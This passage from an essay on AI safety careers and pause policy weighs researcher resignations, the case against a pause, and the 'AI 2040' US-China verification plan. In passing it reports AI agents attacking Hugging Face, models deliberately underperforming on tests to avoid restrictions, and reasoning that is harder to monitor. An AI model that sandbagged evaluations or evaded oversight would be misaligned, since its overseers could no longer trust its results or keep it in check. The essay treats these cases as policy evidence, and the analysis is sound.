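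The effect of Coxon's resignation is harder to judge because so much else happened that summer. OpenAI had already paused some training in August, and Anthropic had announced delays on 31 August, so neither decision could have been a response to him. Amodei published his call for a slower pace five days after Coxon's post, but he probably didn't come up with a three-step plan in that time, and Anthropic had already asked in June for the ability to slow development. Coxon more plausibly affected when Amodei published and how quickly Altman and others agreed with Amodei.

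Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who thinks extinction is too unlikely to be worth discussing, agrees with Noahpinion that the timing of Coxon's post helped it spread (*One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, 2026). He also points to preparation. Coxon had arranged an exclusive story with the Wall Street Journal, and Lambert suspects that Coxon asked advocacy groups to spread the news. Kokotajlo happened to appear on Joe Rogan's podcast the same day. Researchers who resign in the future can prepare in the same way, but they can't recreate the conditions of that summer.

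Employees who stayed deserve some of the credit for Coxon's impact. He told the Journal that METR's report on the Hugging Face attack had shocked him, and he resigned days after reading it. METR could write that report partly because Korbak and others inside OpenAI worked with it. If every worried employee had quit in 2024, METR would have had less help, and Coxon might have had less to react to.

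Robinson's resignation gives the clearest standard for judging a company's response. He had overseen safety reports on twelve major launches in three and a half years at OpenAI, and his main worries were more ordinary than extinction. In his resignation essay, which Mowshowitz quoted at length on thezvi, he wrote that he knew of no colleague with experience of keeping aircraft or nuclear reactors safe. He wanted companies to hire such people and adopt the layers of checks used in those industries. He also wanted new science that could show, before anyone built more capable models, whether they would behave well when unobserved. Achiam, who was still at OpenAI, publicly called the core of this criticism substantial and correct.

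If OpenAI hires several experienced safety engineers in the next year and gives them power to delay a launch, Robinson will have a good claim to have influenced that decision. Sharma and Coxon would be much harder to credit with a particular reform, because neither asked for anything so specific.

Pressure can also change a company's policy without anyone resigning. Late in 2026 critics attacked Anthropic for privately promoting a draft law that would have made it very hard for the government to halt a dangerous training run. Anthropic agreed to rewrite the part that restricted state laws, but Wiblin noted that its proposed changes still wouldn't let states themselves stop training. He thinks such campaigns work partly because many people at the companies want to do the right thing, and partly because managers fear that staff will conclude they work for the bad guys. If he is right, outside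 critics get some of their influence from the possibility that employees who have stayed quiet will leave.

### Who can be replaced

Halberstadt claims that someone equally talented but less worried will take any alignment job a worried person refuses, while Alexander claims that top researchers are nearly irreplaceable. Both can be right, because Halberstadt is talking about one applicant and Alexander is talking about dozens of established researchers leaving at once.

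The commenter doubted Halberstadt's claim partly because they knew alignment staff at leading companies who were unreliable or unproductive for long periods. They also argued that if somebody else would do the alignment job equally well, a worried applicant is free to work at METR or Encode, which struggle to find good people and need staff who care about extreme risks. Halberstadt largely agreed on this point, replying that the advice was for people whose alternative was an ordinary software job, and that anyone with a more useful safety job should keep it.

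A company may also be able to replace an employee's work but not her judgement. It can probably find another recent graduate to run standard evaluations, but the replacement may be less willing to say that a test is misleading. OpenAI can hire another writer of safety reports, but not one with Robinson's years of watching how it makes decisions. Korbak's technical skills may be easier to replace than the trust he had built with METR. Few people can do the work of a leading pretraining researcher, which is why her threat to leave carries so much weight.

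OpenAI kept releasing models after losing half its safety staff, so its products evidently didn't depend on them. This doesn't show that anyone took over their safety research, since a company can release a model without it. Not everyone who stays uses the influence that Halberstadt values. The same commenter thought that most alignment staff don't speak up loudly, though some of those who speak up have a huge effect. A researcher who stays quiet and would be easy to replace has little reason to prefer working inside a company.

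### Terms that people set for themselves

Some researchers try to protect their independence before they join a company. Carlsmith, for example, negotiated what he could publish. Anthropic must approve what he writes about his work there, but he can write freely about everything else, including AI, if he makes clear that he speaks only for himself. He informally keeps its communications staff updated on the AI-related writing he plans.

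This agreement guards against formal censorship, but Carlsmith could still write less because he is too busy or doesn't want to upset colleagues. He said that if he couldn't write as much as he wanted, he would treat that as a strong reason to leave. He also said he wouldn't feel obliged to defend Anthropic, or to object every time he disagreed with it. Outsiders therefore can't tell from his silence what he thinks of a decision.

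He also worried that the company would change his views. He had published many of them before joining and planned to stay in touch with people who disagreed, but he wouldn't rule out moving closer to his colleagues' opinions. That seems reasonable, because he might learn something. If he does change his mind, readers will be able to see it by comparing his earlier writing, but they may not be able to tell whether the evidence or the company caused the change.

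Money creates a more direct conflict. Carlsmith pointed out that an employee with influence over safety decisions can affect the value of her own shares. When Kokotajlo left OpenAI, he gave up equity so that he could criticise the company. Altman later said that "vested equity is vested equity, full stop", but Stein-Perlman noted that OpenAI had left some doubt about whether former staff could always take part in the sales that let them turn shares into cash. Giving up shares removes that reason to keep quiet, but if an employee does so only when she leaves, it can't protect her judgement while she works there. Her salary, friendships and standing may also give her such strong reasons to stay that the shares hardly matter.

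Halberstadt advises people to publish their red lines before they start, so that friends can hold them to account. This guards against a gradual lowering of standards, but red lines are hard to word. People can argue endlessly about whether a company has become reckless, and a more precise promise can force a bad decision. A researcher who had promised to leave OpenAI if it released a model at its "critical" level would have had to go in September 2026, even if she thought Astra's safeguards were adequate. Friends also can't hold her to a red line if the company crosses it in secret. Carlsmith named personal grounds for leaving, such as concluding that he had made a mistake or could do better work elsewhere, but he named no act by Anthropic that would be enough to make him leave.

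People who fear that quitting alone would achieve nothing could sign the conditional pledge proposed in *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*. They would stop capabilities work only once enough colleagues had signed. The proposal suggests that a growing list could influence the public even before then, since the signatories would be offering to make a sacrifice. But enough people may never sign, and a signatory could feel that she had done her part while continuing to work as before.

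Some people who leave AI companies still make the case for working there. Miles Brundage left OpenAI in 2024 because he hoped to have more influence over the wider field. But in *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, he said that safety work there was particularly valuable, as was product or capabilities work by people who used their position to push for more care.

A researcher at an outside evaluator doesn't hold shares in the AI company or owe it an employee's duty, but she still depends on what companies will show her. METR and its contractor had six days in OpenAI's offices to study the Hugging Face attack, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data*. Anthropic later gave METR staff "employee-like access", with office space and internal tools, but told its own employees not to discuss model architectures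 with them because of the risk of leaks. Balesni and Korbak had worried most about architecture, since a new design could make a model's reasoning unreadable. Evaluators also need company employees to talk to them, and Wang fears that employees will now be too frightened to tell auditors what is happening.

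## Whether a pause would help and whether it can be had

Red lines, pledges and outside evaluators are ways of coping with a continuing race. Most of the researchers who rely on them believe that a pause would be best but won't happen. Some people who know the field well disagree that a pause would be best, and others have spent the past year working out how governments could bring one about.

### The case that a pause would backfire

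In *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023), the AI researcher Nora Belrose argued that a moratorium would increase the risk of catastrophe. She expected it to damage alignment research, push development towards less careful people, and cause a jump in capability when it ended.

Alignment researchers need to watch how a system behaves, correct it and try again, because nobody gets a complex system right the first time. A pause in 2023 would have limited them to studying models no stronger than GPT-4, which Belrose thought companies could already align fairly well. She took the years before GPT-3 appeared in 2020 as evidence of what a pause would do. Researchers then had nothing resembling a general intelligence to study, so they worked on theory and argued about philosophy, and she thought most of the results were useless or misleading.

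She also expected any realistic pause to cover only some Western countries. The least cautious researchers would work for companies elsewhere, perhaps remotely, and illegal laboratories would rent computers abroad. Governments outside the pause would try to attract investment. As their countries caught up, voters and companies in the pausing countries would press to end the pause quickly.

Belrose most feared that a pause would end abruptly. The computing power that a dollar buys had been doubling about every two and a half years. At that rate, it would grow sixteenfold during a ten-year pause and 256-fold during a twenty-year one. Like Karnofsky, she expected companies to skip the intermediate models that researchers would have learned from once the pause ended. She thought almost all the catastrophic risk from misalignment came from such jumps.

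She opposed even a pause that worked. She thought a worldwide ban would probably need a global government to enforce it, and she put the chance of permanent tyranny at roughly 30% to 40% if such an effort succeeded. She put the risk of catastrophe from an alignment failure at only 1% to 2%. On those figures, a perfect pause removes at most two percentage points of risk and adds at least thirty. If a pause instead cut the risk of catastrophe from 40% to 10%, as in the earlier example, it would remove thirty points. Even then, if permanent tyranny is as bad as extinction, the benefit would only equal her lower figure for tyranny. A supporter of a global pause therefore has to dispute her estimate of tyranny as well as her optimism about alignment.

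David Manheim, who took part in the same debate, did dispute it. He said people had made the same prediction about nuclear arms control, but treaties mostly contained the weapons without producing a world dictatorship. He also thought Belrose was attacking a temporary halt in a few countries, which he didn't support. He wanted governments to start monitoring computing power and applying existing laws to AI, and to work towards an international agreement forbidding dangerous systems until their developers had shown they were safe. Belrose replied that calling a partial pause a stopgap doesn't guarantee that the global agreement will ever arrive. She was right, though her objection applies more to starting with a few countries than to the agreement itself.

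Another commenter offered to bet up to $1,000 that Manheim could not name a powerful, profitable or militarily useful technology that the world had effectively banned in the past 150 years. Manheim suggested human cloning and CFCs, the refrigerant gases that damaged the ozone layer. Neither is very similar to AI, because industry found substitutes for CFCs and human cloning has no clear military use. Nuclear weapons are a better comparison, but the great powers agreed to limit them only after building thousands. These precedents suggest that governments can restrain a dangerous technology, but it is doubtful that they can do so before they have it.

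### How her premises have held up

Belrose's claim that researchers need strong models looks better now than it did in 2023. Researchers could have learned little from GPT-4 about models that recognise tests or break into other companies' systems, and GPT-4 could not have run Anthropic's experiment with automated researchers. But this is an argument about when to pause, and her first objection gets weaker with each new generation of models. A halt at GPT-4 would have kept researchers from studying these problems, but if development stopped now, they would still have Astra to study, and they are far from understanding it.

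Her optimism about alignment has held up less well. She called AI systems "white boxes" because developers can read and change every number inside them. She thought gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts those numbers during training, was almost impossible to trick. If a system were secretly planning to kill you, she argued, training would detect the plan and almost surely make it less likely. Since then, models have deliberately done badly on tests to avoid being held back, and OpenAI has found Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than its predecessor's. These cases show that developers can read every number in a model and still not know what it is doing, though they don't prove that a murderous plan could survive training.

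She also assumed that progress would be gradual unless a pause disrupted it. AI systems now do much of the work of building their successors. If METR's estimate of how much this has sped up Anthropic is even partly right, people who want gradual progress may have to slow development to get it.

Nobody has tested her prediction that development would move abroad, because no government has paused it. So far, she has been right that countries would not agree to pause together. She complained, fairly, that the proposals of 2023 mostly ignored hardware, but the most detailed proposal of 2026 begins with it.

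### AI 2040: Plan A

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026), a year-by-year account of how the United States and China might delay superintelligence. The group called it a recommendation, not a prediction. Ryan Greenblatt is one of its six authors, but the plan's letters don't match those in his own list. In the scenario, companies would build superintelligence in 2030 if they kept racing, but a deal between the two governments delays it until 2040. This is an arms control deal, as Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* observes.

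Neither government trusts the other, so the deal has to work even if both are looking for ways to cheat. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the plan's text, described the main steps in *Introducing Plan A*. The two countries first take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, which only a few companies design and a few factories make. They then find the chips that already exist. Most are in data centres the size of small cities, and inspectors can trace many of the others through sales records. The AI Futures Project estimates that inspectors could find 98.5% of them. Both countries move their chips to licensed sites, where the other side's inspectors can check what the chips are doing.

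The plan separates data centres that serve customers from those that train models. Engineers would limit the connections between chips in the customer-serving centres, which would make training there extremely inefficient, and customers' conversations would stay private. At the training centres, companies would have to publish nearly everything, including their training methods. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that this would let outside scientists spot dangerous research early and make it hard for a company to hide a political bias in a chatbot used by a hundred million people. It would also let other companies and countries catch up, which he wants because he fears that whoever has sole control of superintelligence could dominate everyone else.

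Both countries would keep developing AI under a shared limit on capability, which they would raise together, then pause in the mid-2030s when AI systems matched the best human experts. They would use those systems, under heavy guard, to work on alignment, and the pause would continue if that work failed. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* reports that the first verification equipment would cost less than $10 billion and add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the price of each new data centre. Alexander thought the technology would be ready in one or two years.

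A cheat could still use the missing 1.5% of chips. Kokotajlo's rough guess is that a tenth of the computing power makes AI research three times slower. By that rule, a secret project with 1.5% of the chips would need about seven years for a step that took open racers one year with all of them. The AI Futures Project thinks a secret project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. The gap between seven years and ten is large for a deal meant to last about that long. The secret project could also read everything the open laboratories published.

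The same rule explains why the plan includes a way to destroy computers. If the deal collapses after chips have multiplied a hundredfold, the new race will go about ten times as fast as the old one. The AI Futures Project takes this jump, which is the one Belrose describes, seriously, so its plan would give each government switches that could destroy the other's new data centres. As a cruder safeguard, the United States might build its new centres in Mongolia and China might build its own in Canada, so that each could easily seize the other's. Kokotajlo hopes that if the deal collapsed, the two countries would destroy the machines without starting a war.

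### What Kokotajlo expects

The AI Futures Project put the chance that Plan A, or something like it, happens at 5% to 20%. Kokotajlo gave about a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if governments adopt it. Overall, he thinks researchers will not solve alignment in time.

Kokotajlo became slightly more hopeful after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. His interviewer at Lawfare noted in August that he had raised his estimate for Plan A from 15% to 18% and lowered his estimate for racing at full speed from 30% to 20%. The other seven points he took from racing presumably went to other ways of slowing down, such as a delay of a few months or an attempt to hold China back by force. If the risk without Plan A is 50%, which is on the low side for him, the extra three points for Plan A reduce the total risk from about 45% to 44%.

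Kokotajlo also now thinks the US government should regulate its own companies before it reaches a deal with China, whereas in the scenario it does little until then. He argues that American voters want regulation whatever China does, and that a working domestic system would give China something to join. 80,000 Hours adds that Chinese developers largely build on American progress, so slowing American development would also slow China's.

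One domestic measure on his list would require companies to use at least 80% of their computing power to serve customers, leaving at most 20% for research. If a company now uses 60% for research, the rule would cut its research computing to a third of the current level. By Kokotajlo's rule of thumb, its research would then slow by a factor of about 1.7. A government could do this without a treaty, but it would give up some of its lead if China's developers do not depend on American progress.

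### Objections to the deal

In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, the writer Dave Friedman argued that Washington would reject the terms that would attract China. Those terms would give China American algorithms, time to catch up and a place near the frontier. Beijing would see a deal that kept America far ahead as containment. Better inspections don't solve this, because the two sides would still disagree about who ends up with the power.

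Whether both sides could accept any terms depends on how dangerous they think the race is. Suppose American officials value a surviving world at 0.86 if the race continues, since America would probably win it, and at 0.7 if they share the lead. If the deal still carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, it is worth about 0.6 to them, so they should prefer it only if they think racing carries a risk above roughly 31%. These figures are invented, apart from the 15%, but officials who put the danger of racing at 5% would refuse the deal on almost any plausible figures. Friedman's objection is therefore strongest now and would weaken if officials became more frightened.

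A deal could also collapse after it is signed. Alexander pointed out that the START treaties, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, lasted for decades before Russia's war in Ukraine undid them, while the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two years. He wants to finish the work within a decade or two because a deal might not last, and because better chips and methods may eventually let people train dangerous models on ordinary university equipment. Stopping that might require the intrusive policing Belrose feared. Under Plan A, each country regulates its own companies, which makes tyranny less likely than it would be under a single world regulator, but the risk of tyranny grows as the pause gets longer.

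Inspectors will also have to interpret what they find, which measuring devices can't do for them. If the records for a Chinese data centre don't add up, somebody must decide whether this is an accounting mistake or a secret project, while two suspicious governments wait for the answer.

In the LessWrong discussion of the plan, a commenter objected that restricting big data centres won't help if researchers discover a method that produces superintelligence on modest hardware. He thought publishing all research would make such a discovery more likely, and wanted governments to ban people from sharing new methods. Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project replied that secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge the risks, though he was open to stricter rules if the political will appeared. Another commenter pointed out that if the method were kept secret and only the American and Chinese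 governments knew it, either could use it without the other finding out.

Kokotajlo has a more cautious alternative to Plan A, called Plan S, which shuts down frontier development. He told the commenters that it was a serious proposal and might even be better than Plan A. One of the people who built the scenario's website preferred a third version, in which governments severely restrict the supply of chips but let algorithms improve. He thought that in many cases this alone would gain 15 to 30 years. These people agree that a long slowdown would help, but disagree about whether to slow chip supply, algorithmic progress or both, and a researcher who says only that "a pause" would be best hasn't specified which.

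### The politics up to December 2026

No government has agreed to halt frontier development. President Trump has refused a slowdown, and his Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, has claimed that China would not pause. China might well keep going if America stopped alone, but Bessent's claim is less convincing for a deal that binds both countries, since China is behind and, as Alexander noted, would benefit from an enforced tie. China's leadership dismissed Amodei's call for a slower pace, but he had paired that call with limits on chip exports to China, so the leadership's reaction is weak evidence of how it would respond to equal terms.

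The two governments have at least begun to talk. After Trump met Xi Jinping in September 2026, Axios reported that Washington had announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue, which American officials called a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and China's statement called the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Neither limits what anyone may train. The channel would still be useful to a later agreement, because governments that can't discuss an accident are unlikely to let each other inspect data centres.

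In the United States, the summer's attacks by AI agents changed what politicians were willing to say more than they changed the law. In September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that would ban superintelligence. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *AI 185 preference cascade* that it suddenly seemed "not so crazy" to think such a bill might pass. At the end of the month Trump and the leading technology companies signed an accord on AI safety, which Trump called morally binding but which has no legal force. But according to Mowshowitz in *AI #188*, the accord gave the companies permission to meet and agree on safety standards, which competition law had made risky. In the same post he reported that the White House was cutting off the UK's AI Security Institute, one of the few outside bodies that had tested Astra thoroughly.

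By late November American senators were calling for action on AI, as Mowshowitz noted in *AI #196*. The companies had also asked for binding rules, most recently in the five-part proposal for legislation in Amodei's second essay on pacing. When the leading companies ask for regulation and a government still declines to impose it, company resistance is no longer a good explanation for the lack of a pause. The remaining obstacle is mostly political, at least in the United States, though the companies might still fight any bill strict enough to matter.

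Polls suggest American voters would go further than their government. Common Dreams reported that 68% of them backed the Sanders and Casar bill. Its headline called the bill a pause, whereas Mowshowitz called it an outright ban, and people may feel differently about the two. In the October survey of AI authors, far fewer wanted a halt than wanted some kind of restraint. Senators also want to know how many people would change their vote over AI, which a poll doesn't show.

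A researcher who said in 2023 that no pause was coming could have cited the silence of both companies and politicians. In December 2026 she can still make that forecast, and Kokotajlo also thinks a deal is unlikely, putting the chance at 18%. But that is about the chance of rolling a particular number on a die, and people often plan for outcomes that likely.

### Whether expecting failure helps to cause it

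Katja Grace complained in her 2022 essay on slowing down AI that people in the field had dismissed the idea without much thought. She listed valuable technologies that people had held back, including human cloning, genetically modified food and nuclear power. Many of those who considered coordination hopeless were willing to attempt extraordinary technical feats, and she suggested that they might have found more to do if they had put the same ingenuity into politics.

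Her examples show that restraint is possible, though most of them involved no arms race. Later events support her on a narrower point, that forecasts about what is politically possible in AI have been poor and deserve little confidence. Few people in 2022 would have predicted that more than a thousand employees of frontier companies would ask for the means to slow development, or that their chief executives would join them.

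Predicting that a pause will fail can make it more likely to fail. Suppose a pause has a 4% chance if no researchers work towards it and a 13% chance if 300 do, and that researchers will work on it only if they think its chance is above 10%. If they all expect 4%, they stay away and the chance remains 4%, but if they expect 13%, 300 of them join and it rises to 13%. Either forecast proves correct because researchers act on it. However, each researcher adds only 0.03 percentage points on average, so one person's pessimism does little damage. And if 300 researchers would raise the chance only from 4% to 4.1%, their pessimism would be accurate and nearly harmless. Nobody knows which case is closer to the truth.

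A researcher's private forecast of the chance of a pause is separate from what she says and does, and it changes nothing until she acts on it. She should make it as accurate as she can, and it would be foolish to raise it because a higher number is more inspiring.

A public forecast can do more harm, particularly when the speaker is an insider or an official. As in the stag hunt, each side's willingness to hold back depends on what it expects of the other. An American official who hears from experts that China will never slow down may see no point in holding back, and Chinese officials who hear him repeat it may see no point either. Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, criticized Plan A on similar grounds. He thought Kokotajlo was reinforcing the race with China by talking about it so much. Ngo suggested denying that anyone could win the race, since the winner would lose control of the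 AI. Kokotajlo said he had used language already used in Washington, but conceded to Lawfare that Ngo might be right.

A researcher who says only "There will be no pause" encourages people to give up. It is better to say "I want a pause, I think it has a one in six chance, and here is what would improve it", which tells people the same about the odds and gives them something to do. Kokotajlo has said roughly this, and he and his colleagues spent a year on a plan that they think will probably not happen. Mowshowitz, in a newsletter heading, recommends asking first whether you would ideally want a pause and only then how to get one. This order is good because people who start with feasibility often never get to whether they want a pause, and politicians then don't learn what the experts want.

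Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Being Against Handoverism*, quoted Ruxandra Teslo, who had told a reporter that some people building AI want an outside force to stop them but feel unable to stop on their own. When these people say that no pause is coming, they seem to be partly predicting their own behavior. A legislator who heard only that forecast would conclude that they expect to continue, without learning that they would welcome a law to stop them.

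A researcher's work can make a pause less likely even if she never mentions her forecast. Capabilities work does this most directly, because it shortens the time governments have to negotiate. If superintelligence is three years away and verification equipment takes two years to build, a worker who helps bring superintelligence eighteen months closer leaves too little time to get the equipment ready. An alignment researcher does less to lower the chance of a pause, but politicians may still take her presence at a frontier company as a sign that the situation is under control. She can correct that impression by saying publicly that she would prefer a pause, if her employer lets her.

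It is fair to accuse people of self-fulfilling pessimism if they tell governments that a pause is impossible, or if they speed up development because they expect a pause to fail. The accusation is much weaker against someone who does safety research, gives an honest estimate of a pause's chances when asked, and supports a pause in public.

### Whether technical work and advocacy compete

Alignment research and campaigning for a pause draw partly on different people and money, so a researcher does not always have to choose between them. Few alignment researchers would make good lobbyists, and most campaigners can't study the inside of a model. A researcher can also support a pause in very little time by signing a letter or mentioning her view in an interview.

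Some technical work makes a pause easier to get. 80,000 Hours lists several projects for people who understand hardware, such as devices that verify what a data centre is doing, kits that restrict existing chips to serving customers, and tools that let inspectors audit a site without reading private data. These would be useful under almost any agreement, but work on them has to start early because they take a year or two to develop. If a frightening incident made both governments willing to sign, that willingness might fade before the equipment was ready. Even someone who gives a deal only a 5% chance can have good reason to build these tools.

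Researchers can also study the deals themselves. In *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*, Larsen (2026) wrote that nobody had publicly worked through a rival plan in nearly as much depth as Plan A, and asked people to write detailed scenarios for the rivals. A researcher who doubts Plan A could help by finding where it fails.

Work towards a pause and safety research compete more directly for money and for people who could do either job. Many safety organisations depend on a small number of donors, and a grant for verification devices can't also pay for alignment experiments. A generalist can join a policy group or an alignment team, but seldom both. For insiders, the scarcest resource may be their influence. An employee who has used up some of her managers' goodwill by demanding a halt may find them less receptive when she asks for another month of testing.

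Plan A needs both kinds of work, because it uses the slowdown for years of alignment research. The two still compete for each new grant and recruit. The earlier calculation of how to divide a hundred people applies to those choices, even for a recruit who expects a pause to fail.
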